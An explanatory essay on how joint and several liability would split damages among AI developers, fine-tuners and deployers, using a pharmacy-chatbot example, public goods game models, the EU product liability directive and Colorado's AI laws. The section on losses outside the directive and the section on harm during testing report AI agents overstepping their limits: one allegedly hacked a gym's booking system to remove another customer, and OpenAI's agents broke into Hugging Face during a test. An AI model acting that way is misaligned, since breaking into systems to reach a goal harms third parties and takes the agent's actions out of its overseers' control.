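# Joint and several liability for AI developers and deployers, and the limits of punishing groups

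## AI supply chains, joint and several liability, and the public goods game

Joint and several liability is a rule of tort law, the branch of law that lets people claim compensation for wrongful injuries. When two or more parties are liable for the same harm, the rule allows the injured person to collect the full damages from any one of them. Economists worked out its effects on older kinds of harm. The running example in Kornhauser and Revesz's encyclopedia entry, *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), is a pair of firms that dump hazardous waste in the same landfill. AI products raise the question of shared liability again because several firms usually contribute to one product, and when it hurts someone, it may be hard to tell whose work failed.

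Joint and several liability can make each firm pay for its partners' mistakes. That could lead firms to choose careful partners and monitor them. It could also lead each firm to spend less on safety because it expects the others to pay part of any damages. Evolutionary game theory offers models of a similar situation, in which a whole group pays a fine because one member failed to do its part. Those models build on the public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by holding back.

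### One chatbot, three firms

Suppose three firms are behind a chatbot that answers patients' questions for a chain of pharmacies. The developer, a firm that trains an AI model others build on, made the general language model. The fine-tuner, a firm that trains an existing model further for its own purpose, trained that model on medical text and sells the result. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the firm that puts the system to use with customers, staff or the public. In practice, the developer's and fine-tuner's jobs overlap. According to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), the developer supplies the model and the computing infrastructure for fine-tuning, while the other firm brings its data and knowledge of the field. Two companies built assistants for lawyers from OpenAI's models in this way.

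The developer can test its model for dangerous answers, train it to refuse or to hedge, and tell customers about the weaknesses it finds. This work reaches every product that uses the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the effect of safety training with a formula. If the developer trains on n safety examples and a downstream firm adds k of its own, the firm's product has a safety level of k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and reflects how well general examples carry over to the firm's task. With ρ at 0.5, 10,000 examples from the developer do as much for the pharmacy chatbot as 100 well-chosen ones from the fine-tuner, but only the developer's examples also help the travel agency that uses the same model.

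Fine-tuning can affect a model's safety more than anything the developer did. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 1,100 high-risk medical queries, on subjects such as overdoses and drug interactions, and had another model, GPT-5, grade the answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6 percent of the queries. One medical version of Llama, UltraMedical, gave unsafe answers to 61.2 percent, and a different medical version to 4.8 percent. So a fine-tuner can remove most of the developer's safety work or keep nearly all of it, and a buyer cannot tell which from the label "medical".

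*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical models with three general ones on 200 real patients' questions and found hardly any difference in overall risk, with every model averaging between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 5. However, two of the medical models scored lower on mentions of high-risk drugs and higher on assertions made without a caveat such as "may" or "consult your doctor". This result is somewhat uncertain because the AI judges who scored the answers agreed least on those two categories. If it holds, a fine-tuner could pass an overall safety test with a product that misleads patients in a new way.

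The pharmacy chain decides who may use the chatbot and for what. It writes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation), and it can install filters or have a pharmacist read the riskier answers. Filters alone do not fix a bad model. Li and colleagues tested four filters and found that they stopped some unsafe answers but blocked crudely and did little to steer patients toward safe help.

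None of the three firms can see all of this. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is split along the chain. Developers know their models' limits and typical failures but not how customers will use them, while the firm at the other end understands the use but may never hear of the failures. One likely cause is commercial secrecy, and another is that some risks arise only when the firms' work is combined. For example, if the fine-tuner's training made the chatbot more confident and the pharmacy's system prompt asks for short replies, the chatbot may leave out the warnings even though each firm's own tests looked fine. Each organisation in the chain can also add its own prompt and, according to *Position is Power* (2025), sees only what it added. A firm sees little beyond the partners it has contracts with, a limit researchers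 call the accountability horizon. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) credits the term to Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues. The pharmacy has a contract with the fine-tuner and perhaps none with the developer.

### Who pays the patient

A patient on a blood thinner asks the chatbot whether she may take a common painkiller. It answers yes, and she suffers an internal bleed. Evidence in court shows that the developer's own tests had found the model missing drug interactions, and that the developer told nobody. The fine-tuner never tested for such interactions, and the pharmacy had dropped its pharmacist's review to save money.

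Her bleed is an indivisible injury, meaning a single harm that nobody can sensibly split into the parts each firm caused. Under the American Law Institute's older summary of tort law, as quoted on Schachtman Law, a lawyer's website, courts should divide damages when there are distinct harms or a reasonable basis for working out what each cause contributed to a single harm. If the pharmacy had also leaked her medical records, that would be a distinct harm for which the pharmacy alone was responsible. Kornhauser (2013) observes in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* that in such cases each wrongdoer bears the right costs without any joint rule. A jury can assign each firm a percentage of fault for the bleed, but those percentages are a judgment about responsibility and don't divide the injury itself.

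Suppose the damages are 100, the jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the fine-tuner and 20 percent to the pharmacy, and all three can pay. Under several (or proportionate) liability, each firm owes only its own share, so the patient has to collect from all three to recover in full. Under joint and several liability, she may demand the full 100 from any one of them, though she cannot collect twice. She would probably pick the pharmacy, the only firm whose name she knows. The pharmacy then has a right of contribution, a claim against the other liable parties for whatever it paid beyond its share. It can recover 50 from the developer and 30 from the fine-tuner.

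| Rule | Who pays the patient | Developer's final bill | Fine-tuner's final bill | Deployer's final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Each firm pays its share | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Joint and several, contribution by fault | Deployer pays 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Joint and several, contribution in equal parts | Deployer pays 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Joint and several, no contribution | Deployer pays 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

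The last two rows are real possibilities. Kornhauser and Revesz report that contribution is usually either proportional to fault or split equally. Alabama allows no contribution between joint wrongdoers, with a few exceptions, according to the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's survey *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026).

Firms can also change how much each finally pays by agreeing to an indemnity, a contract term under which one party bears another's liability. A developer with a strong bargaining position might demand one from the fine-tuner, which would then end up paying 80 of the 100. The patient's claim would not change. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider developers and deployers well placed to strike such bargains, since both are likely to be corporations.

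The final bills are the same in the first two rows of the table. As long as every liable firm can pay and contribution follows fault, the choice between the two rules mostly determines who has to pursue the firms for payment. Under several liability the patient must find and pursue all three firms, while under joint and several liability the pharmacy must pursue the others. Whoever has to do this also bears the risk that one of the firms is insolvent, in which case the final bills differ between the two rules.

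Most American states use a modified form of joint and several liability in which, broadly, a defendant owes the whole sum only if its share of fault reaches a threshold. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer count 29 such states, along with seven that use pure joint and several liability and 14 that use pure several liability. The exact wording can decide a case. Under the Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, joint liability normally begins above 50 percent, so the developer in the example, at exactly 50 percent, would owe only 50. In Iowa it begins at 50 percent, but the Iowa Legislature's *Joint and several liability* (2022) limits it to economic damages, such as medical bills and lost wages. If 60 of the patient's 100 were for economic damages and 40 were for pain, she could collect all of the 60 and half of the 40 from the developer, for a total of 80.

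One more percentage point of fault would double the developer's exposure in Texas, from 50 to 100. That gives jurors who sympathise with the patient a reason to raise the developer's share of fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this effect in an experiment in which 199 mock jurors divided fault in invented cases about generative AI. Some of the jurors learned of a rule with a similar threshold before they gave their final figures, and they rarely moved any party across it.

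### The public goods game

In the public goods game, each of N players chooses whether to contribute an amount c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of r and is then divided equally among all N players, including those who contributed nothing. Players who contribute are called cooperators, and the rest are called defectors. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) starts from this standard version.

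Let N = 5, c = 1 and r = 3. A contribution of 1 becomes 3 in the pool, and each of the five players, including the contributor, receives 0.6. The contributor's net cost is 0.4, which Sasaki and Uchida write as c(1 − r/N). If all five contribute, the pool holds 15 and each player receives 3, a net gain of 2, compared with 0 if nobody contributes.

If one player holds back while the other four pay, the pool holds 12 and each share is 2.4. The four cooperators each come out 1.4 ahead, while the defector comes out 2.4 ahead, more than the 2 it would have earned by paying. The gain from holding back is 0.4 however many of the others pay, so a player who cares only about its own earnings never has a reason to pay.

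The conflict exists because the multiplier r is smaller than the number of players N. If only two players shared the pool, a contribution would return 1.5 to the player who made it, and contributing would be the selfish choice. With ten players, it would return 0.3.

Evolutionary models don't assume that players reason all this out. They start with a large population in which some people always pay and others never do, and they put people into groups of five at random. After playing, people tend to copy those who earned more. A strategy that earns more than the average spreads, faster the bigger its lead, and one that earns less becomes rarer. The replicator equation describes this mathematically. It came from the study of biological evolution, where successful organisms leave more offspring, but *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) proves that copying leads to the same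 equation when the population is very large and people imitate only those who did better than themselves.

In the five-player game, cooperators earn on average 0.4 less than defectors, however many of each there are. Players copy those who earn more, so the share of cooperators, x, shrinks at the rate 0.4x(1 − x), which is slow while defectors are rare and fastest when the two are equally common. The average player earns 2x, so a population that starts with 90 percent cooperators earns 1.8 per player at first and eventually loses nearly all of it.

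A fine on defectors changes these sums, and in many models the outcome then depends on how many cooperators there were at the start. Chance also matters when the population is small, and few firms train the leading AI models. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (2024) simulates a finite population. Players who punish defectors took over in two of four runs, ordinary cooperators in one and defectors in one. But chance made very little difference when the population started far from the dividing line between outcomes.

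### Safety spending as the contribution

The comparison to be tested treats a firm's safety spending as its contribution, the resulting reduction in harm as the pool that benefits every firm involved in the product, and liability as the sanction on the group. The comparison fits exactly under some assumptions. Suppose five firms always split the damages from a product equally, and each $1 that any of them spends on safety cuts the total expected damages by $3. A firm that spends $1 then reduces its own expected damages by $0.60 and those of each of the other four firms by the same amount.

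Tsoy's model of the AI market, in which accidents cost only the downstream firms money, has some of the same features. The developer's safety work helps every firm that uses its AI, but the fees it negotiates do not fully pay it for that benefit, so it may spend too little even when those firms would together be willing to pay for more. The downstream firms also cut their own safety spending as the developer's rises. A firm that wants a safety level of 100 and gets 60 from the developer adds only 40.

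Other parts of the model do not look like a public goods game. A downstream firm's own safety work benefits nobody else, and competition generally pushes such firms to spend more on it than would be best for the industry's profits, whereas free-riding would lead them to spend less. Tsoy also sets aside catastrophic accidents.

The sanction is the weaker part of the comparison. A collective sanction punishes every member of a group for what one or some of them did. Joint and several liability applies only to firms that are themselves liable, and contribution then shifts the cost back toward the firms at fault. In the pharmacy case, with three solvent firms and contribution by fault, the firms end up paying 50, 30 and 20, and none of them pays for a partner's mistake. The rule becomes a group penalty only to the extent that contribution fails to divide the cost by fault. This happens when the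 cost is split equally (the pharmacy then pays 33.3 for 20 percent of the fault), when state law bars contribution, or when a partner has no money. Whether a firm in that position spends more on safety probably depends on how many partners share the exposure and how much it costs to check partners' work that the firm can barely see.

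## Laws and bills that hold AI developers and deployers liable for the same harm

The main law that applies joint and several liability to AI products is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the EU's older rules on defective products. In August 2025, Colorado's legislature considered a joint and several liability clause specific to AI but dropped it within days. In May 2026 it passed a law that divides fault between developer and deployer instead. Politicians in Brussels and Washington have since called for new AI liability laws, but a law can make several firms liable without making each of them liable for all the damage.

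### Product liability in the EU

A company can be liable under the Directive without having been careless. The injured person must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, which settles a long dispute about whether the 1985 rules covered it.

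The new rules cover only products that first go on sale or into use on or after 9 December 2026, so a chatbot that went on sale in 2025 stays under the old ones. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally could not use the new rules against a company, because a directive binds governments and applies to private firms only through national law.

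Suppose the patient who bled internally after using the pharmacy chatbot lives in an EU country that has passed its law implementing the Directive. The Directive has no special rule for fine-tuning, but its general categories would probably apply to the three firms as follows.

| Firm | Why it could be liable | What it could prove to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It made a defective component, and that component made the chatbot defective | The defect came from the design of the finished chatbot or from the fine-tuner's instructions |
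| Fine-tuner | It made the finished product, or substantially modified someone else's | If it only modified the product: the defect relates to a part that its changes did not affect |
| Pharmacy, using its own brand name | It presents itself as the manufacturer | Nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time (a defence open to all the firms, though countries may restrict it) |
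| Pharmacy, using the fine-tuner's brand name | It is a distributor, liable only if the patient cannot identify a responsible firm in the EU | It named such a firm, or its own supplier, within a month of her request |

As the maker of the finished product, the fine-tuner is liable for defects in its components, including the developer's model. It may therefore have to pay the patient for a weakness that the developer knew about and did not disclose. A rule that makes the fine-tuner pay without being at fault is closer to a collective sanction than one that holds each firm liable only for its own fault.

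A fine-tuner could rarely escape liability by arguing that it only modified the developer's product, since anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or raise the level of risk. UltraMedical, the medical version of Llama that proved far less safe than the original in Li and colleagues' tests, would surely meet the second condition. Whether it met the first would depend on what Meta had foreseen.

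The modifier's own defence is easier to imagine for older products. A workshop that puts a new engine in a van can show that it did not cause a fault in the seat belts. Fine-tuning can change numbers throughout a neural network, so a fine-tuner may struggle to identify a part that it did not change.

A developer, like any manufacturer, can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and "control" includes changes by other firms that it authorises or consents to. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service clearly authorises some changes. If a court treated the chatbot as a modified version of the developer's product, the developer could be liable for a danger that the fine-tuner introduced. If the court treated the base model as a component,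 the developer could instead argue that the defect came from the design of the finished chatbot. Courts will have to choose between these readings and decide whether a licence that lets anyone modify a downloadable model amounts to consent.

### Who pays in the end under the Directive

When two or more firms are liable for the same damage, the patient can hold them jointly and severally liable, so she could claim her full 100 from the fine-tuner alone. No contract term can limit or exclude what a firm owes her, and a firm does not owe her less because a third party also contributed to the damage. If the pharmacy were only a distributor, its decision to drop the pharmacist's review would count as a third party's contribution, and the fine-tuner would still owe her the full amount. Her own fault, such as ignoring a clear warning, may reduce her damages.

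A firm that has paid the patient then has a right of recourse (the EU's term for contribution) against the other liable firms "in accordance with national law". The Directive lets the patient claim the full sum from a single firm, but how the firms divide that sum depends on 27 national legal systems. One country may divide it by fault and another equally, so the pharmacy's final share for the same accident could differ between countries.

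The Directive itself makes one exception to recourse. A manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product cannot recover from that firm if the manufacturer waived the right by contract and the firm was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market, even if it has since grown. Broadly, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. These figures include partner and linked companies, so a large developer could not qualify by selling through a small subsidiary.

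Suppose the pharmacy builds the fine-tuner's chatbot into its own app, the fine-tuner is a start-up, and the pharmacy has signed such a waiver. The patient collects 100 from the pharmacy. If national law divides the damages by fault, the pharmacy recovers the developer's 50 but must bear its own 20 and the fine-tuner's 30. The fine-tuner then pays nothing for its failure to test. However, the patient could have sued the fine-tuner first, because the waiver doesn't protect it against the patient. The waiver also doesn't bind the developer, which never signed it.

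The rules of evidence will probably influence whom she sues. If her claim is plausible, a court can order a firm to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The firm can rebut these presumptions, but they make it easier for her to win against the fine-tuner, which made the finished chatbot. To win against the developer, she would also have to establish that the base model was the defective part. That is a reason to sue only the fine-tuner and let it pursue the developer, though the fine-tuner would then need evidence about a model it did not train.

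### Losses outside the Directive

Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used only for work, data used professionally, and the defective product itself.

Many of the harms that AI agents cause are not on the EU's list. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. That customer has probably suffered no damage on the list, and the gym, if it is a company, cannot claim under the Directive at all. National law may still give them other claims, which the Directive does not affect.

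The Directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the fine-tuner had started from a model built by volunteers, the volunteers would owe nothing under the Directive. The fine-tuner would still be liable for the product it sold and would have one fewer party to recover from. Models that large companies give away are harder to classify, because supplying something free of charge can still be a commercial activity.

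A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program usually has no claim under the Directive either, because missing out on a job is not among the losses it covers. Colorado's lawmakers started with this kind of harm.

### Colorado's joint liability clause

In 2024 Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination through AI in decisions about such things as jobs, loans and housing. The law gave developers and deployers separate duties to use reasonable care. It had not taken effect when Governor Jared Polis called a special session in August 2025 and asked legislators to revise it.

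The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have replaced the state's 2024 law. As introduced, it would have made the developer and deployer jointly and severally liable for any violation of law "facilitated by the deployer's use" of the system. This clause would have expressly overridden section 13-21-111.5 of Colorado's statutes, which normally provides for several liability. The 2024 law almost certainly had no such rule, since the bill's summary lists it among the replacement provisions and the 2024 law's passages on developers' and deployers' duties contain nothing like it.

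If an employer had used a hiring program that unlawfully screened out older applicants, a rejected applicant with a valid claim could have collected full damages from the developer under the clause, even if the employer's choice of settings had caused the bias. Because the clause made developers liable even when their only contribution to the harm was supplying the system, it was much closer to a collective sanction than ordinary joint and several liability is.

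The developer would have escaped joint liability if it could show that the violation resulted from the deployer's misuse and that it had taken all reasonable steps, "contractual or otherwise", to prevent that misuse. It would also have had to show either that it neither intended nor could have foreseen the misuse, or that it had specifically forbidden the misuse in its disclosures to the deployer. Because a prohibition alone would not have been enough, the developer would have had a reason to check on its customers, since a record of those checks could help it avoid liability for their misuse.

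Accounts differ on when the clause appeared. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* attributes it to an amendment that Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, introduced late on Sunday 24 August. But the clause was already in the bill when Rodriguez introduced it, which Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) dates to Thursday 21 August. A later committee version from the Colorado General Assembly kept the clause and the misuse defence and added an exemption for open-source developers. The Sum & Substance also reports that Sunday's amendment removed "safe-harbor language" from the original bill. The most likely explanation is that the amendment removed the misuse defence and made the existing clause much harsher.

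Legislators, consumer groups and part of the industry had a tentative deal on Sunday night, but it fell apart on Monday. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the dispute was mainly over how liable developers and deployers should be for discrimination. Rodriguez then cut everything from the bill except a delay of the 2024 law to 30 June 2026, and the Senate passed it 32 to 2. Polis signed it on 28 August.

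Opponents argued that joint liability would drive AI firms out of the state. Loren Furman, the head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said it would make Colorado the only state with such a system, increase legal risk for every business and reduce opportunities to develop AI. Furman had a point if she meant a clause written specifically for AI, but most states already have some form of joint and several liability, and a developer that is itself at fault may already owe all of a plaintiff's damages there. The Boulder Chamber reported that businesses were pausing expansions and considering moves. Those businesses were waiting for relief from the 2024 law, which had no joint liability clause, so their complaints are weak evidence of what the proposed clause would have done.

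Supporters said the firms that make and sell these systems should answer for them. "They didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make," Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor, said of the technology companies. Titone took her name off the bill in protest at the delay. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, had testified for the bill at a committee hearing (Colorado General Assembly, 2025). In press reports of the dispute, both camps argued about accountability, jobs and investment, but hardly discussed whether the clause would have led anyone to test a hiring program more thoroughly.

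### Colorado's law of 2026

Rodriguez tried again in the regular session, and the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Krieg DeVault notes, and relies on Colorado's existing laws against discrimination.

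If an automated system materially influences a decision about something like a job or a loan, and someone sues for unlawful discrimination, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer in proportion to their fault. The law creates no new joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law permits. In the hiring example, if the damages are 100 and the court puts 60 percent of the fault on the developer, the applicant would normally have to collect 60 from the developer and 40 from the employer.

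The developer owes its own share only if the employer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. In 2025 the developer would have had to prove misuse and show its efforts to prevent it. Under this part of the new law, a use outside the intended ones is enough to free it from liability. A developer could therefore gain from describing the intended uses narrowly and not looking closely at what customers do. The law partly limits this by requiring developers to tell deployers about intended uses, known risks and known limitations.

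Fine-tuning can move liability to another firm. A company that deliberately modifies a general system into a tool for covered decisions counts as a developer. The original developer stops counting as one if an unaffiliated company's changes alter the system's intended use. So if a start-up turns a general language model into a hiring program, the firm that trained the model will probably no longer count as a developer, leaving the start-up and the employer to share the fault. In the EU, by contrast, the maker of a defective component stays liable alongside the maker of the finished product.

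The EU forbids firms to limit by contract what they owe the injured person but mostly leaves contracts between firms to national law. Colorado voids contract terms between developer and deployer that would shift damages for a firm's own discriminatory acts or omissions onto its partner. This matters for incentives because an indemnity can spare the firm at fault from paying. If the developer in the hiring example had made the employer promise to cover its 60, the promise would be void. The rule has an exception for a developer that made the required disclosures and whose customer used the system in an unintended way. Firms may still buy insurance, which can spread the same cost without a partner's help.

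None of this would help the pharmacy's patient in Colorado, because the liability provisions concern discrimination. Her claim for a physical injury would fall under the state's ordinary law, where liability is generally several.

### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

According to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission proposed a second directive on AI, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The proposal covered fault-based claims and would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation. It left the division of liability among several wrongdoers to national law, so reviving it as written would not impose joint liability.

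On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued in the European Parliament over whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI firms to a phone charger manufacturer, which everyone expects to pay if its charger explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety.

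Each side overlooks something about existing law. The new product liability rules already treat commercial AI software much like the charger when it injures a person or damages a home. The gap is in other losses, such as those of a hacked business. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but a fine does not compensate anyone. The centre-right is also divided. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. The calls for a new act are about whether AI firms should be liable at all for these other losses. The drafters would have to decide separately whether each firm would owe the full sum.

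Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that U.S. senators of both parties want the makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Such a law would put a developer and a deployer in the same lawsuit, but it would not by itself make either pay the other's share. Unless a statute provided for that, courts would apply general rules, which vary by state.

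Most American plaintiffs will have to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without fault) on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and that firms that host or deploy a model should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm. This view supports dividing liability by contribution, which is compatible with either joint or several liability.

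### Harm during testing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The EU's product liability rules would not have compensated Hugging Face, because it is a company. A private person would also face an obstacle, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and a firm that develops software for its own use can be its manufacturer. The rules might therefore cover a lab that uses an unreleased model for ordinary work in its European offices, but they probably would not cover one that only tests the model in California.

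Colorado's 2025 clause applied only once a deployer used the system. The 2026 law depends on a decision about a real person, and it excludes systems used solely for research if they play no part in such a decision. Ordinary negligence law has no such limit, so a plaintiff can argue that a company tested a dangerous model carelessly even if it never sold the model. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, which may lead to cases under existing law.

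Van Sparrentak wants a new European act to cover testing and development explicitly. Such an act could make a developer pay for accidents that the Directive does not now cover, but a developer that tests its own model usually has no fine-tuner or deployer to share liability with. Joint and several liability would add little in such cases unless a cloud provider or an outside evaluator was also liable, or lawmakers went further and made rival labs pay too.

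## How dividing the damages changes what each firm spends on safety

A firm that cares only about money spends on safety until an extra dollar reduces its own expected liability by only a dollar. That dollar may prevent far more than a dollar of harm, but the rest of the benefit goes to other people. The firm's safety spending therefore depends on the share of the damages it ultimately pays.

### What a share of the damages is worth

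Suppose the pharmacy chatbot would cause expected harm of 1,000 a year if nobody spent anything on safety. Each firm that spends x on safety lowers that figure by 20√x, so spending has diminishing returns. A firm's first 25 units of spending prevent expected harm of 100, and preventing the next 100 takes another 75 units.

The best outcome for everyone has the lowest sum of expected harm and safety spending. When a firm spends x, one more unit of spending prevents 10/√x of expected harm, which equals 1 when x is 100. So each of the three firms should spend 100. Expected harm then falls to 400, and the total cost is 700.

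Under strict liability, firms pay whether or not they were careless. If each firm owes a fixed share s of the damages, it gains only 10s/√x from another unit of spending, so it stops at 100s². With equal shares, three firms spend 11.1 each and five firms spend 4 each.

| Who finally bears the damages | Developer spends | Fine-tuner spends | Pharmacy spends | Expected harm | Harm plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
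| Best outcome, for comparison | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 700 |
| All three equally | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 800 | 833 |
| Fixed shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent | 25 | 9 | 4 | 800 | 838 |
| The pharmacy alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 800 | 900 |

The harm is 800 however the damages are divided, because a firm with share s prevents harm of 200s and the shares add up to one. Five firms sharing equally would also prevent only 200, although they would prevent all 1,000 if each spent 100. With a different formula, the total would vary with the division, but a firm that pays less than the whole bill would still spend too little. With five equal shares, each firm stops when its next unit of spending would still prevent harm of 5. This is the public goods game again, with returns that shrink as the contribution grows.

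When a firm's share of the damages depends on what it does, the firm ignores less of the harm it adds, but still ignores some. In Kornhauser and Revesz's landfill example, each firm pays in proportion to the waste it dumped, and damage rises faster than the amount of waste. Suppose damage equals the square of the total waste. Two firms that dump 10 units each cause damage of 400 and pay 200 apiece. If one of them dumps an eleventh unit, the damage rises by 41, but that firm's bill rises by only 31 because its neighbour pays the other 10. The firm therefore ignores about a quarter of the harm it adds, compared with half under fixed equal shares.

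When contribution works perfectly, solvent firms pay the same amount in the end under joint and several liability as under several liability, so they spend the same on safety. Kornhauser and Revesz reach this conclusion for strict liability. But if suing the developer would cost the pharmacy more than it could recover, the pharmacy pays all the damages, which is the outcome in the last row of the table.

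The two rules also give different results when a court might hold one firm liable and clear another. Kornhauser and Revesz take a claim of 100 against two defendants who are equally at fault, each with an independent 50 percent chance of losing. Under several liability, the plaintiff can expect 50, or 25 from each defendant. Under joint and several liability, she collects the full 100 unless both defendants win, so she can expect 75, or 37.50 from each. Kornhauser points out that the claim's higher value also changes how much care the defendants take. In this case, joint and several liability counteracts the dilution by raising each firm's expected liability by half.

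### Negligence and the firm that alone falls short

Under a negligence rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and a firm that meets it owes nothing. In the chatbot example, the standard might be 100, with two of the firms meeting it. If the third spends only 64, it alone is at fault and bears all the remaining expected harm of 440. Its total cost is then 504, compared with 100 if it had met the standard.

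A situation where all three firms are careless and split the damages would not last either. If each spent 11.1 on safety, each would face a total cost of about 278, and any one of them could cut its own cost to 100 by meeting the standard.

Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, reached this result for negligence in general, and Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, gives a short proof for two firms. Suppose both firms found carelessness cheaper than due care. Their combined spending on safety plus all the damages would then be less than the cost of due care alone. This is impossible because the due-care standard is the level at which spending plus damages is lowest. At least one firm would therefore rather comply. The proof doesn't depend on how the firms divide the damages, so it holds with contribution by fault,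 equal contribution or no contribution.

The division matters again if the law attributes some of the harm to firms that did nothing wrong. In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, Kornhauser and Revesz (1989) found several common law apportionment rules inefficient, and their landfill example shows how this can happen. One firm meets the standard and the other dumps too much. If several liability assigns shares by the amount of waste, the careless firm pays only its own share, and nobody pays the rest because the careful firm is not liable.

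The same thing can happen with the chatbot. Suppose damages cover only the extra harm that due care would have prevented, which is 200 − 20√x when only one firm is careless and it spends x. If that firm has to pay all the damages, it does best by spending 100, since spending only 64 would save it 36 but leave it owing 40. If it has to pay only a third, it does best by spending 11.1. Its total cost is then about 56, less than the 100 it would spend on due care, so it would choose to be negligent. Shares based on fault avoid this problem because a firm that alone is careless has 100 percent of the fault. Several liability then deters it as well as joint and several liability does.

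A careless firm can also escape liability by disputing causation. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If two firms' failures were each enough to cause the harm, each firm can argue that the harm would have happened without its own failure. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) examines two other approaches. The NESS test asks whether a firm's failure was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The Shapley value averages what each firm adds to the harm over every order in which the firms could have acted. Both approaches give firms the right incentives when the firms act at the same time. Firms in an AI supply chain usually act one after another, so this result may not apply to them.

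The bigger practical difficulty is that a court has to know what due care is and whether each firm took it. Landes and Posner thought that allowing for some actual negligence would not change their conclusion about contribution. Golding shows that this holds only if the firms know no more than the court when they choose how much care to take. If the court measures care with random error that the firms cannot predict, a suitably adjusted standard of care usually still works, with or without contribution. If the firms know more than the court, contribution can work better than no contribution, because the court can then adjust the shares as well as the standard. An AI developer almost certainly knows more about its own tests than a judge does, which is an argument for keeping contribution.

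Even under a perfect negligence rule, the patients bear the remaining harm of 400. A firm that has met the standard has no reason to consider whether a chatbot should answer questions about drug interactions at all, or how many people should use it. Under strict liability, the firm would pay its share of that harm and might sell the product to fewer pharmacies.

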